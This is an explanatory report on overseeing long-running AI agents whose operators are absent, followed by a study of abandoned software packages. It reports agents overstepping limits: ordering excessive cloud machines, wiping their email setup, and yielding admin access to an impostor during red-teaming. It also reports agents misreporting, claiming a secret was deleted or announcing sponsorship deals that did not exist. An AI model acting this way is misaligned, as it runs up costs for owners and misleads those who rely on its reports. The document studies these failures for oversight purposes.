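# Oversight of long-running AI agents after their human operators stop paying attention

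## How an agent comes to run without anyone watching

A long-running agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions over hours, days or months, restarting itself on a schedule, in response to events or from saved state. Businesses use such agents to label bug reports, review new code, investigate alarms and sort email, and some private users run one on a home computer. An agent normally has an operator, who watches and directs it from day to day, and an owner, the person or organisation responsible for it. In a small firm one person may be both. The agent can work while both are away, which is much of its appeal but also makes oversight difficult. Operator absence is any state in which nobody able to correct an agent is following what it does, whether for a lunch hour or permanently.

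Osmani (2026), in *Long-running Agents*, separates three senses of "long-running": reasoning through many dependent steps, a process that runs for hours or days and may call the model thousands of times, and an agent whose identity and memory outlast any single task. The last two senses are the ones that matter for oversight, because an agent can keep running for a year without being especially good at planning.

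### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and returns text. On its own, the model does nothing between requests and keeps nothing from one request to the next. An ordinary program, which engineers call a harness, runs a loop that sends the model the task, reads the reply, carries out any action the reply specifies and sends back the result. The actions available to the agent, such as running a command or sending an email, are its tools. Its memory, saved in files or a database, holds the plan and a record of the work so far. A scheduler starts the loop at a set time or when an event occurs.

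Osmani describes what programmers call the Ralph loop, a short script that picks the next unfinished task from a list, builds a prompt from it, calls the agent, runs tests, records what happened, updates the list and starts again. The model starts each round with no memory of earlier ones and catches up by reading the files. No step requires a person unless the script's author adds one. Osmani estimates that an engineer can build a working long-running agent this way in an evening.

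Commercial versions are carefully built to survive breakdowns. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that kept the log, the loop and the workspace together in one container, a sealed-off slice of a server. When a container failed, the session was lost. Anthropic's engineers then separated the three parts. The log now sits outside the loop, so if the loop crashes, a new copy can fetch the log and resume from the last event. If the workspace fails, the loop can set up another from a standard recipe. Access tokens are kept out of reach of the code that the model writes, many of them in a separate vault. These decisions are sensible, but they also remove a crude protection against forgotten programs, which used to crash eventually and not restart.

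Cloudflare's developer guide *Long-running agents* describes an agent as something that "exists continuously but runs intermittently". After about two minutes without work, the agent goes to sleep and uses no computing power. A web request, an incoming email, a call from another agent or a stored alarm wakes it, and the platform loads its saved state and hands it the event. Cloudflare gives the example of 10,000 agents that are each active 1% of the time, so about 100 are running at any moment. Somebody who checks which programs are running would miss about 99 in every 100 of these agents. An idle agent also adds almost nothing to the bill, so the charges are unlikely to prompt anyone to ask about it.

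Home users can get something similar from OpenClaw, an agent program they run on their own machines. According to OpenClaw's *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)*, its scheduler runs outside the model and saves jobs to disk so that a restart does not lose them. A job's output can go to a chat channel or to another program's web address. It can also go "nowhere", according to OpenClaw's *Automations*.

### What keeps it going

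An agent needs five things to keep running: a trigger, computing power, access to a model, credentials and money. With cloud scheduled tasks, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, all five can be in place with nobody there. The user saves a prompt, chooses the code and outside services the agent may use, and attaches one or more triggers.

The agent can start on a schedule, at most once an hour. A request from another program can also start it, as can an event on the code-hosting site GitHub, such as a colleague proposing a change. The colleague may not know that the agent exists or that its operator is away. Osmani calls agents that wait on a stream of events "ambient" and says they run unsupervised for long stretches.

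The agent runs on Anthropic's servers, unless an organisation supplies its own computing power, and keeps working when the operator's laptop is shut. The operator's subscription includes access to the model. When scheduled runs use up the subscription's allowance, the service rejects further runs until the allowance resets. If an organisation has turned on usage credits, runs can continue past the allowance and are billed by usage.

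Credentials are the logins, keys and permissions that let an agent into other systems. A new scheduled task includes every outside service the operator has connected, unless the operator removes some, and the agent's actions there appear under the operator's name. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports findings on such permissions from the security vendor Nudge Security. An employee typically grants one by clicking "allow", and it stays in place until someone revokes it, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool.

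Developers who pay for a model by use often buy credit in advance, but an unattended agent may not stop when that credit runs out, because the account can buy more automatically. OpenAI turns on automatic reloading by default when a customer sets up prepaid billing, and the monthly limit on reloads is optional. Anthropic also offers automatic reloading, which buys more credit whenever the balance falls below a threshold the customer has chosen. Turning reloading off limits the agent to the prepaid balance. If reloading is on and has no monthly limit, the agent can keep spending up to the payment card's limit. Osmani warns that without a hard cap an agent can use up a week's budget in an afternoon.

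Requests for permission bring a person back only some of the time. Anthropic's cloud runs normally begin in a mode where a second model allows or blocks the actions that would otherwise wait for approval, and a run stops for a human only in certain cases, such as after repeated blocks. Some users also approve every request they get.

Designers can build agents to stop on their own, and Anthropic has done this in two ways. A scheduled task that loses its connection to GitHub skips its runs and turns itself off after 72 hours. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* describes the other stop, which applies to a lighter kind of repeating job that runs inside an open session on the user's own machine. Seven days after it is created, the job runs once more and then deletes itself, which Anthropic says limits how long a forgotten job can run. Users who want a more durable job can move to the cloud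 version.

### Four degrees of absence

How much an absence matters depends on who is left to step in.

In the mildest case, the operator is present and still has the login, knowledge and authority to oversee the agent, but has no reason to check on it. Routine status signals may not give them one. Anthropic labels a scheduled run as succeeded when the session ends without a reported failure, and cautions that the label does not tell the user whether the work got done. Blocked requests and unfinished jobs show up only in the transcript. Reading transcripts is slow, and Osmani lists auditing 24 hours of autonomous activity among the unsolved problems. An operator who does check must also be able to reach the controls. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) describes how Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, found her OpenClaw agents deleting her entire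 inbox despite an instruction to ask first. She had to run to the computer that hosted them.

An operator may also be temporarily away because they are asleep, on a flight or in hospital. In that case, a deputy can step in, meaning a named second person with the knowledge and access to take over. Anthropic's scheduled tasks belong to one person's account and teammates do not share them, so a colleague may see messages arriving under the absent operator's name but be unable to stop them. An administrator can turn off scheduled tasks, but only for every member of the organisation at once. A useful deputy therefore needs a personal login to the agent's controls, a description of what the agent is supposed to be doing, and permission to stop it without contacting anyone first.

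When an operator leaves but the organisation remains, the power to intervene passes to managers and IT administrators. They can block accounts, replace keys and cancel cards, but they may not know that the agent exists. Agents often run on the permission or key of the employee who made them, so system logs show the employee and not the agent, as Markovic explains. They also run inside the platforms where people built them and off company devices, so tools that monitor laptops miss them. Administrators need an inventory that names the person currently responsible for each agent, and somebody who understands each agent's work well enough to judge what stopping it would break. Without a named person, an agent can become orphaned, which means it can still act although no current person is answerable for it.

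In the last case, the firm has dissolved or a sole trader has died, and no one has taken over. Those who could still act are mostly outsiders: the hosting company, the model's provider, the bank, the businesses that receive the agent's messages or orders, and perhaps an executor or liquidator. Most of them could cut off at least one of the five things the agent needs, but they would first have to learn that it exists and be satisfied that they had the right to act. They are also unlikely to know what it was for. A few of the agent's supports lapse without anyone acting. Anthropic puts scheduled tasks on hold while a subscription is paused, and OpenAI's prepaid credits expire after one year, although automatic reloading can replace them for as long as the card works.

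### How common are dormant and ownerless agents?

No independent count of orphaned agents seems to exist. The nearest figures are for dormant agents and come from Arrakis Security, which sells a remedy for them. Hackread's *Arrakis Security Report Finds 76% of AI Agents Are Dormant* (2026) is the company's own press release, dated 21 October. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* that Arrakis examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks and noted when each had last run. About 76% of the agents that were switched on had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days.

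The 60-day figure is more quotable, but the 180-day figure of 44% is a better guide to neglect. An agent that runs once a quarter goes about 90 days between runs, so the 60-day test would count it as dormant roughly a third of the time, even though it is doing exactly what its owner wants. The 180-day test would never count that agent as dormant, though it would still catch a job that runs once a year.

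Dormancy also doesn't show whether an agent has an owner. Arrakis would class an agent as active if it still runs every night, even if its creator left in March. An agent needed only in emergencies may sit idle for months and still have a diligent owner. The share of ownerless agents could therefore be higher or lower than either percentage. Tal Baron, the chief executive of Arrakis, says that unused agents keep their access because "in most companies nobody owns it". He may well be right, but the dates on which agents last ran cannot confirm it.

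The Arrakis data are more persuasive on what a dormant agent can still do. About a quarter of the dormant agents would start in response to an unsigned request from outside the organisation, meaning one with no proof of who sent it. Of all the agents examined, 19% used keys and tokens that never expire. Pogorelec notes that an agent woken in this way has whatever access its stored credentials allow.

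Nudge Security, which also drew on its own customers' systems, counted all agents, whether or not they had owners. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. More than half had agents on two or more platforms, each with its own console to check. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that many organisations lack a real-time inventory of their agents, in a study commissioned by another vendor, Zenity. All three companies stand to sell more if the problem looks large. Two of the samples consist of firms that already buy security products, which could bias the numbers in either direction. Such firms may be better organised than most, or they may have bought the product because they were badly organised.

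In an August 2025 notice, *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls*, Microsoft told administrators about a new "Missing an Owner" dashboard card for finding agents whose creators had left the organisation. Administrators could block or delete these agents in the admin portal, but only if people had made them with one of two Microsoft building tools. The ability to assign a new owner was due that October. The notice gives no figure for how many agents were ownerless, but Microsoft probably would not have added the card if such agents were very rare.

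### An invented example: the clinic group

In this invented example, a group of clinics uses an agent to order its supplies. The agent places 8 orders a day at an average of $500 each, or about $4,000 a day, and a cap limits its spending to $5,000 a day. If ordering stops, the stock lasts 6 days. The agent has one operator and one deputy.

Suppose the operator takes two weeks off and the deputy does not step in. If the agent orders every day, it will place about 112 orders worth $56,000 that nobody reviews. If it goes wrong, the cap limits its spending to $70,000. Switching it off for the two weeks would avoid that risk but create a worse one, because the clinics would run out of supplies after 6 days and go without for the other 8.

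A resignation could have the same effect by accident. If the agent buys through the operator's own login and the IT department closes that login on the operator's last day, ordering stops and the 6 days begin. If the clinic group closed down with the agent still running, suppliers might keep delivering to a locked building until a payment failed.

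## How unattended AI agents have failed

An operator who returns after a week away sees little of what an agent did beyond a bill, a stack of messages and perhaps a positive report, so it helps to sort failures by how they look from outside. Some agents overspend, some repeat themselves endlessly, some drift from their task, and some keep reporting that they are working normally after the useful work has stopped. In other cases, somebody received a warning and did nothing. These groups overlap. For example, the best-known case of overspending was partly a case of repetition.

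### Where the evidence comes from

The evidence comes from experiments and anecdotes. In the experiments, researchers or companies deliberately ran agents and kept logs. The largest covered here are a red-teaming exercise (an organised attempt to make a system fail) reported in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) and a set of AI-run radio stations. The anecdotes come from people whose agents went wrong in ordinary use, or from bystanders who wrote about the failures.

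These cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Nobody knows how many people gave an agent a cloud account in May 2026 and got what they wanted for a few dollars, because people rarely write about uneventful runs. Some expensive failures probably also go unreported out of embarrassment, so the published cases could overstate or understate how often agents fail.

The experiments have a different problem, which is that they tested agents under attack. Shapira and colleagues had twenty researchers try to break six agents for two weeks, and they found at least ten significant security breaches. Dividing those breaches by twelve agent-weeks would not give the failure rate of an agent doing routine work such as filing invoices. The team wrote that it wanted to show that such weaknesses exist, not to estimate how often they cause trouble. The cases are more useful for learning how long a failure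 ran, what brought it to light, and what an earlier look would have found.

### Runaway spending

DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practise the routing techniques used on the internet. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces a request that an account named JertLinc3522 opened there on 9 May 2026. The account presented itself as a friendly AI agent whose user had asked it to join the network, get fully connected and create an index of it. The agent said its instructions kept it from writing code in git repositories, the shared stores where DN42 keeps its registrations, and asked an administrator to register it instead. It also said its key to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, would expire the following week. DN42's members told it to read the manual and closed the request.

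The operator had restricted what the agent could write but had not limited its purchases. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, the agent had full access to the operator's AWS account. For the scan, it ordered five large machines, each with 48 virtual processors and a network connection of 22.5 gigabits per second. It added load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, and some small on-demand programs. The stated aim was to scan at 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case something failed. Most of DN42 runs on small rented servers, and members thought one such server, at $5 a month, could have handled the scan.

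The agent then repeatedly deployed its AWS template, which described a set of machines and services for AWS to build together. Each repeat duplicated the machines, the load balancers and everything else in the template.

The operator noticed about a day after the agent began, when several charges appeared on their card. They stopped the agent and wrote on DN42's site that the cost was too high. About an hour later, according to Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a seller of controls for AI agents, an email to DN42's mailing list gave the bill as $6,531.30 and included a request for donations in cryptocurrency. AWS later reduced the charge to $1,894. The operator promised to restart with a restricted key and a limit on scanning speed, though nobody has shown that this happened. In the chat logs, the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". DN42's members banned the agent and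 ruled that only real people could take part.

Spread evenly over 24 hours, the bill comes to about $272 an hour. By checking the list of running machines, the operator could have seen five servers far out of proportion to the task after the first deployment, and duplicates after the second. AWS logs each launch within minutes, so an alert on large machines could have reached the operator while the cost was still small. The billing page would have helped much less because it can lag by up to a day. That lag is a reason to put a hard cap on what an agent can order. If the operator had been away until the key expired, a week at the same rate would have cost about $45,700. Even then, machines already running would have stayed on, because an expired key only stops new orders.

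The story rests on Lan Tian's account and the operator's statements. Kelly notes that outsiders cannot freely check the original request or the mailing-list message, and that the public record does not show whether the operator had set up spending alerts. The case therefore shows what happens without an effective control, but not that a control failed. Kelly's employer would benefit from the stronger claim, so Kelly's caution deserves some credit.

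A large charge also doesn't show who caused it. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 in one day after thieves took its access keys and ran AI models on its account. On a card statement, this looks much like the DN42 case, but stopping the agency's own software would not have stopped the charges. Someone who returns to such a bill needs to check which credential made the requests, and from where, before deciding what to shut off.

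### Endless loops

A loop can consist entirely of sensible steps. Mumega's *What 1.191B Tokens Taught Us About Agent Supervision* describes a group of agents whose rule was to acknowledge each worker agent's progress report and immediately hand over the next small step. Although each step ended, the job as a whole had no end point. On 9 May 2026, the system worked through 88 numbered steps in just over six hours and used about 1.191 billion tokens, the fragments of text by which providers measure and bill a model's work.

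That is a new step roughly every four minutes, each using about 13.5 million tokens. Someone who checked after half an hour would have seen about seven finished steps and a lot of activity, and might well have been pleased. The count would have been useful only if someone had written down beforehand how many steps the job should take. This is an anecdote, and the figures come from counters in Mumega's own tools, but the mechanism is easy to reproduce.

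Shapira and colleagues did try to reproduce it, among other things. They set up six OpenClaw agents, four using the model Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, its own virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of persistent storage, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command on their machines and edit their own instructions. The setup was looser than OpenClaw's security guidance recommends, which warns against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent.

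One researcher, who did not own the agents, tried four times to start a loop. In the first attempt, the researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash checked at lengthening intervals for about three minutes and then stopped, as it should have. In the second, the researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to watch that same file for staleness, so that every check would change the file it was watching. Ash started two background scripts, one to write and one to watch, neither with a condition for stopping, and then announced that the setup was complete.

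In the third attempt, the researcher asked Ash to compare notes with another agent, Flux. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code for comparison. The confusion lasted about six minutes. In the fourth attempt, the researcher told the two agents to answer each other's messages, each time with a thought and a follow-up question. They designed a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had requested, and Flux created a scheduled job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

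Shapira and colleagues first reported that this last exchange went on for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. In the revised version of the study, which links its cases to the agents' logs, they report that it lasted about an hour, after which the agents ended their own relay jobs. The shorter figure is more plausible, because 60,000 tokens over nine days is fewer than 300 an hour, which is very little for two agents that answer every message with a question.

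In an earlier case, an owner saw two agents replying to each other, panicked and took one down, then learned that a user had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers later overestimated another loop while writing it up. Checking the message times and senders' names would have settled both cases in a few minutes.

The background scripts are hard to find because of where they are located.

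Somebody may read a conversation in a channel, but a script appears only in the machine's list of running processes, and it keeps running after the agent has moved on to something else. If the owner had checked that list and the schedule right after the task, they would have found both scripts and Flux's job, whereas the agent's own report would have shown only that the work was finished.

A loop's duration is a poor guide to its cost. Mumega's loop ran for six hours and used roughly 20,000 times as many tokens as the first version of the study reported for the relay. Other loops cost almost nothing but annoy outsiders. One agent in the study was told to check its email and respond when appropriate. It answered the same emails repeatedly because nothing marked them as dealt with. The researchers revised the instruction over several days and finally limited the agent to unread emails. Its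 sent folder would have shown the duplicates as soon as the second round of replies went out.

### Gradual drift from the task

Unlike loops, drift may have no recognisable pattern. Andon Labs, a company that lets AI models run real businesses to see what happens, published a long record of drift in *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok each received the same starting prompt, $20 and full control of a station's music, programming, finances and contact with listeners. They also had to find sponsors.

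Gemini began as the best presenter of the four, warm and natural. After 96 hours it started pairing historical disasters with ironic songs, and introduced Pitbull's "Timber" by mentioning a cyclone that had killed 500,000 people. Later it began using corporate jargon. It went from saying the catchphrase "Stay in the manifest" 80 times a day to 229, and the phrase appeared in 99% of broadcasts for 84 days in a row.

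The Claude station, then using the small model Haiku 4.5, became absorbed in politics after a shooting by immigration officers in Minneapolis and spent the rest of its budget on protest songs. It broadcast complaints about its working conditions and tried to quit. Andon sent automated messages of encouragement, but the model treated them as coming from an authority and became more defiant. Andon thinks the choice of political cause was "probably arbitrary" and that other news would have led to similar behavior.

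Grok mixed its working notes into its broadcasts, including mathematical formatting code, and one segment was just the word "post". It later repeated the same weather message every three minutes for 84 days, or about 40,000 times if it never missed a slot.

GPT stayed on task. It mentioned real political figures and bodies an average of 1.3 times a day and never more than 11 times in a day, while each of the other stations passed 100 on several days. It also had the most varied vocabulary, with distinct words making up 35% of all the words it used (its type-token ratio). This ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, so it is a fair comparison only between stations that said a similar number of words.

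Anyone listening to Grok for ten minutes would have noticed the weather. Gemini's failure would have been harder to catch, because a listener on the second day would have approved of the station, while one on the fifth day might have been appalled. A program that counted repeated phrases would have caught the catchphrase, but it would probably have passed the cyclone segment, which was fluent and original. One good review at the start does little to catch drift. A reviewer needs to return, compare new output with a saved sample from the first days, and read or listen to some of the new output in full.

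The experiment had only one station per model, and Andon changed some of the models along the way, so it cannot show that Gemini is generally prone to jargon or that GPT is generally steady. Even so, the results show that the same instructions can lead to three quite different kinds of trouble, or to none, which makes it hard to list warning signs in advance.

### Good reports after the work has stopped

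In May, Andon moved the Grok station to a newer model, Grok 4.3. The model generated 5,404 messages, but only about 3% contained any spoken text, so listeners heard perhaps 160 of them. A listener would have noticed the same day that the presenter was nearly silent, but a monitor that checked only whether the program was running and the model was responding would have missed the problem. The Grok station also reported sponsorship deals that did not exist, which anyone who checked the bank account would have discovered.

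Agents can report success on a single task in the same way. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked the agent Ash to keep a made-up password secret and later to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting an email, so after some back and forth, and with the researcher's approval, it wiped its local email setup. It lost access to its mail and reported that the secret was gone. The owner checked the mailbox once on the provider's website and found the email still there. Rereading Ash's report would not have revealed the problem.

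OpenClaw's routine check-ins have a related weakness. OpenClaw calls them heartbeats, but engineers use that word for a regular signal whose absence indicates failure. By default, OpenClaw wakes the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist. If nothing needs attention, the agent replies with a set phrase, which OpenClaw hides from the user. The user therefore cannot tell an agent with nothing to report from one whose scheduler has broken. This mattered in the study because, before an upgrade on 10 February, scheduled jobs often failed to run, and somebody had to notice a missed job and start it by hand.

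Storage can also run out without the owner knowing. A researcher sent two agents' mail system more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the email server stopped working after the tenth. The agents had not told their owner that space was running out. A daily check of free storage might have missed such a quick attack, but a test email would have failed at once.

The common remedy is to check the result independently of the agent's own reports. In the clinic example, if the ordering agent started each morning and reported success but placed no orders, the clinics would not notice until the stock ran out six days later. A clerk who counted the orders reaching the supplier would notice after one day.

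### Warnings that nobody acts on

In OpenAI's evaluation incident of summer 2026, staff received warnings weeks before anyone stopped the runs. A second alarm is of limited use once staff have received the first, and people who watch mostly reliable systems tend to discount what they see.

Sometimes the people who notice a problem have no reason to act on it. Members of DN42 discussed the new agent in their chat on the morning of its first request. One remarked that "a person's babysitting in place is still in need", and others worried that an index would mean scanning everyone's machines. They were right, and they raised these concerns roughly a day before the operator learned of the problem. But they were not responsible for the operator's AWS bill, and some of them later fed the agent nonsense and tried to waste its time with traps called tarpits.

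The same thing happened on a small scale with Ash's two endless scripts. The researcher who had requested them asked what would happen with ten files instead of one. Ash correctly warned the researcher about wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop later, but did not warn the server's owner. It left the existing scripts running and offered to build a bigger version.

An agent can also record a warning and later miss it. When a researcher pressed Ash for private information, it marked the requests as suspicious and refused. The researcher then changed their display name to the owner's. In the same channel, Ash noticed that the account number had not changed and refused again. In a new private channel, where it had none of that history, Ash accepted the impostor as its owner, deleted its memory and instruction files, and handed over administrative access. An owner who checked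 the agent's files afterwards would have seen the damage immediately, but if the owner had been on holiday, the impostor would have stayed in charge until they returned.

In another case, a message from the real owner changed the agent's decision. A researcher whom the agent, Ash, had named in a public post without consent demanded one concession after another, until Ash agreed to leave the server. The owner then wrote that the server was Ash's and that Ash could remove anyone who wanted it gone. Ash immediately replied that it would stay. The useful measure for this kind of failure is the time between the first warning and the first action by somebody with authority, which was a little over an hour for Ash and about a day for DN42.

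### Signs of improvement

Newer models do better on long tasks. The AI Village, a public project in which groups of agents pursue open-ended goals on their own computers, compared models from early and late 2025 and found the later ones clearly more capable. In 2025, the agent in Andon's vending business sold goods at a loss and let customers talk it into discounts, but Andon's account from June 2026, after a year of trading, suggests progress.

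There are hints of the same in the other experiments. The Claude radio station has apparently been more stable since it moved to Opus 4.7 in April. On the *Agents of Chaos* website, Shapira lists six cases of safe behaviour alongside the ten vulnerabilities. Ash refused at least 14 attempts to slip it hidden instructions, and one of the two Claude agents warned the other, unprompted, about a researcher who had made the same suspicious request to both.

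But a better model is only part of the explanation. Andon blames the stations' poor business results partly on the overly simple software around the models, which it has since replaced with the system it uses for its shop and café. An upgrade can also replace one fault with another. Andon thought Grok 4.3 sounded more human than ever when it spoke, but it hardly spoke. An operator who changes the model just before going on leave can no longer rely on what they learned about how the old one behaved.

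People may also check an agent less often as it becomes more reliable. Suppose an agent used to fail once in 100 hours of running and its owner checked it every week. A new model fails once in 1,000 hours, so the owner checks every ten weeks. About 1.7 failures will still occur between checks, but a typical failure will now go unseen for five weeks instead of three and a half days.

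## What happens when software packages lose their maintainers

Nobody seems to have followed a large group of agents to see what happens after their operators stop paying attention. Researchers have done this for software packages, which are pieces of code published for others to build on. Package authors also change jobs or lose interest while other people still rely on their work. A package's maintainer, who is often unpaid, fixes faults, answers questions and publishes new versions. A project that uses a package is a dependent project, and the package is one of its dependencies.

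Many packages have only one maintainer. In *A first look at an emerging model of community organizations*, Zimmermann (2020) examined about 50,000 packages that at least two active projects with different owners relied on. Of these, 18% had a single contributor. About a third belonged to an organisation with at least two public members, and only a third of the rest had two or more people with access, which leaves about 45% controlled by one person. Zimmermann thinks the method is more likely to overcount maintainers than undercount them, so the true share may be higher.

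### Why nothing breaks at first

When a maintainer leaves, the last version of the package stays unchanged in the registry, the public site where programmers download packages, and dependent projects keep using it. Problems arise later, when the programming language or another dependency changes, or when someone finds a security hole that nobody will fix.

Miller, Kästner and Vasilescu (2023), in *We Feel Like We're Winging It*, interviewed 33 developers who had dealt with abandoned JavaScript, Python or PHP packages. While moving its product from Python 2 to Python 3, one team found that a core dependency did not work with Python 3 and had to switch to another library. Another developer had to include several versions of the same core libraries because the abandoned package needed old ones and everything else needed new ones. This made the program larger and slower to build.

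Few of the developers reported such concrete problems. Most talked about problems they expected or the time they had spent replacing a package. Seven described cases where abandonment had no meaningful effect. Several worried about security, but none had experienced a security problem caused by an abandoned package. Thirty-three people are too few to show that security problems are rare, and a breach can go unnoticed. Still, the interviews suggest that abandoned packages usually decay slowly.

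Slow decay gives people time to prepare, though many don't use it. Fifteen of the developers described cases where they had not prepared. Those who did prepare often routed every use of a package through one small piece of their own code, so that replacing the package later would require changing little beyond that piece. One developer said that with each abandoned package "we feel like we're winging it", because the team had no written procedure.

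### How often maintainers leave, and who responds

In *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem* (2025), Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues measured how common abandonment is on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. From more than a million packages, they kept the 36,164 that had at least 10,000 downloads in some month between January 2015 and December 2020. They narrowed these to 28,100 by dropping packages that shared a code repository with others, because they could not tell which package the activity belonged to, and packages that had never shown much activity, because a maintainer's departure would not have been visible.

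The study counted a package as abandoned if its maintainer had given explicit notice or if regular work on it had suddenly stopped. Explicit notice meant that the maintainer had turned the package's GitHub page into a read-only archive, added a "no maintenance intended" badge, or written something like "no longer maintained" near the top of the package's description. Work had suddenly stopped if at least two years with ten or more contributions a year were followed by two years with none. A contribution could be a change to the code, a comment on a problem report or the closing of one.

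By these rules, maintainers abandoned 4,108 of the packages, or 15%, within six years. The abandoned packages were about as popular as the rest, measured by GitHub stars (similar to "likes") and peak downloads.

Miller and colleagues treat their count as a lower bound. The silence rule needs two years of records on either side of the departure, so it could only detect packages that went quiet in the middle two of the six years. It also misses maintainers who withdrew gradually but still made a change or two each year. The researchers accepted these gaps because they wanted to be almost certain that every package they counted had lost its maintainer.

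The researchers then took a random sample of 60,000 projects that had used one of the abandoned packages at some point. They found 2,288 that were using one when its maintainer left and whose developers made at least one change afterwards. By September 2023, 419 of these (18%) had removed the package. The researchers measured the response to ordinary updates and to security patches in the same way.

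| Event | Dependent projects studied | Share that responded | Average delay among those that responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer abandons the package | 2,288 | 18% | 13.5 months |
| Maintainer releases an ordinary update | 7,916 | 17% | 10.5 months |
| Maintainer releases a security patch | 3,857 | 44% | 8.5 months |

Developers responded to a package losing its maintainers about as often as to a routine update, and much less often than to a known security hole. The figures for updates and security patches exclude projects whose settings install new versions automatically. Those settings installed a third of the routine updates and 70% of the security patches, but no comparable setting removes an abandoned package.

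The 18% figure probably understates the response of projects that stayed active. The sample included any project whose developers made at least one change after the package's maintainer left, even if they abandoned the project a week later. Developers who quit that soon had little time or reason to respond.

Some projects responded more often than others. The researchers scored each project on whether it had housekeeping files such as a licence, guidelines for contributors and a code of conduct. A project one standard deviation higher on this score had 43% higher odds of removing the package within two years. Projects that kept their other dependencies up to date were also more likely to remove it. Neither the number of maintainers nor the involvement of a company made a clear difference. These are correlations, so they don't show that adding a code of conduct would make anyone more alert.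 Still, they are a reason not to assume that a larger team will notice when a maintainer leaves.

### What an announcement changes

Projects that depended on an abandoned package removed it faster if its maintainer had announced the abandonment. After adjusting for the characteristics of the projects, Miller and colleagues estimated a hazard ratio of 1.58, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.26 to 1.98. This means that at any given moment, a project still using a package whose abandonment had been announced was 1.58 times as likely to remove it as a project still using a silently abandoned one.

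Suppose that each month 1% of the projects still using a silently abandoned package remove it. If the maintainers had announced that they were abandoning it, the figure would be about 1.58%. After a year, about 11% of projects would have removed the package without an announcement, and about 17% with one. The announcement helps, but most projects would still be using abandoned code either way.

The ratio may overstate the effect of the notice itself. A maintainer who posts one may also recommend a replacement, which makes it easier for users to switch. For a silently abandoned package, the researchers also measured time from the last change to the code, when no outsider could have known that it was the last. Part of the ratio therefore reflects the time people needed to realise that the maintainer had gone, though a notice is largely meant to save them that time. Posting one takes a departing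 maintainer a few minutes, so even a modest effect would justify it.

### Which departures matter

A project can have hundreds of dependencies, and developers who are warned every time one loses its maintainers will soon stop reading the warnings. In *Designing Abandabot*, Miller, He and colleagues set out to design a tool that would report only the losses that mattered. They interviewed 22 maintainers of open-source projects about particular packages they used and found four factors that influenced whether losing a package's maintainers would matter to them.

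The maintainers considered how deeply a package was integrated into their project, meaning how much of the project's own code would have to change if the package were lost. They also considered whether a good alternative existed, ideally one that worked in nearly the same way, and how important the package's function was to their project. They disagreed a great deal about this last factor. Some did not care about packages used only for testing, while others considered them essential because of what they had promised their users.

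The last factor was whether changes in other software forced a package to change. A package that reads TypeScript code has to keep up with changes to the language, so it will become outdated without a maintainer. Packages such as isarray and left-pad, which do one small job and depend on almost nothing, could go unmaintained for a long time before anyone noticed a problem.

The researchers then gave a language model these four questions and extracts from a project's code, and asked it to predict whether losing a given package would matter. They compared its predictions with the judgments of 124 maintainers about their own projects. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.5, the tool scored 0.682 against judgments the maintainers made unaided, and 0.840 against those they made after reading its reasoning. People tend to agree with suggestions they are shown, so Miller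 and colleagues treat the two scores as lower and upper bounds. Newer models have long since surpassed the one they used, DeepSeek-V3, so a similar tool would probably do better today.

### Finished or abandoned?

All of these counts may include packages that are silent because they are finished. Left-pad, for example, adds characters to the start of a piece of text, and there is not much left to improve. If many silent packages are like this, the counts overstate neglect.

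To avoid counting finished packages as abandoned, Miller and colleagues' npm study included only packages whose activity fell from regular to none. Looser rules that allowed even three changes a year let in too many packages that were complete but still maintained. Under the stricter rule, a maintainer could still finish a package after two busy years and have no reason to touch it for the next two. This is probably uncommon among popular packages, because users keep reporting problems and a maintainer who is still around will usually answer one eventually. The researchers also repeated their analysis without the packages that later became active again, and the results held.

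Hasan, Yasmin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem*, used a looser rule for Maven, a registry of Java libraries. They counted a library as abandoned if it had no new release in the last two years of a ten-year period. By that standard, developers had abandoned just over half of 403,048 libraries, and about one in four new libraries lasted no more than a year. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the libraries they counted as abandoned may be stable. They defend the two-year cut-off by pointing out that only 6.6% of all the libraries ever went that long between releases.

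That percentage understates how often silent libraries resume releases, because it includes libraries that never fell silent. The Maven figures imply that roughly one in eight or nine of the libraries that went two years without a release later had another. A finished library has no reason to release anything, so the figures are best read as a measure of how many libraries fell silent rather than as evidence that their maintainers have gone.

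One developer in the 2023 interviews rejected the distinction. The developer argued persuasively that even if an abandoned package works perfectly, its users have "to prepare for breakage or vulnerabilities" because nobody else will.

A project that depends on a package needs someone to respond if something goes wrong, and a recent change to the package's code is only indirect evidence that anyone would. Many maintainers of heavily used packages do respond. Saeidi, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *What About Our Bug?*, studied the 500 npm packages with the most dependents and found that maintainers of the median package resolved 70% of the bug reports they were responsible for.

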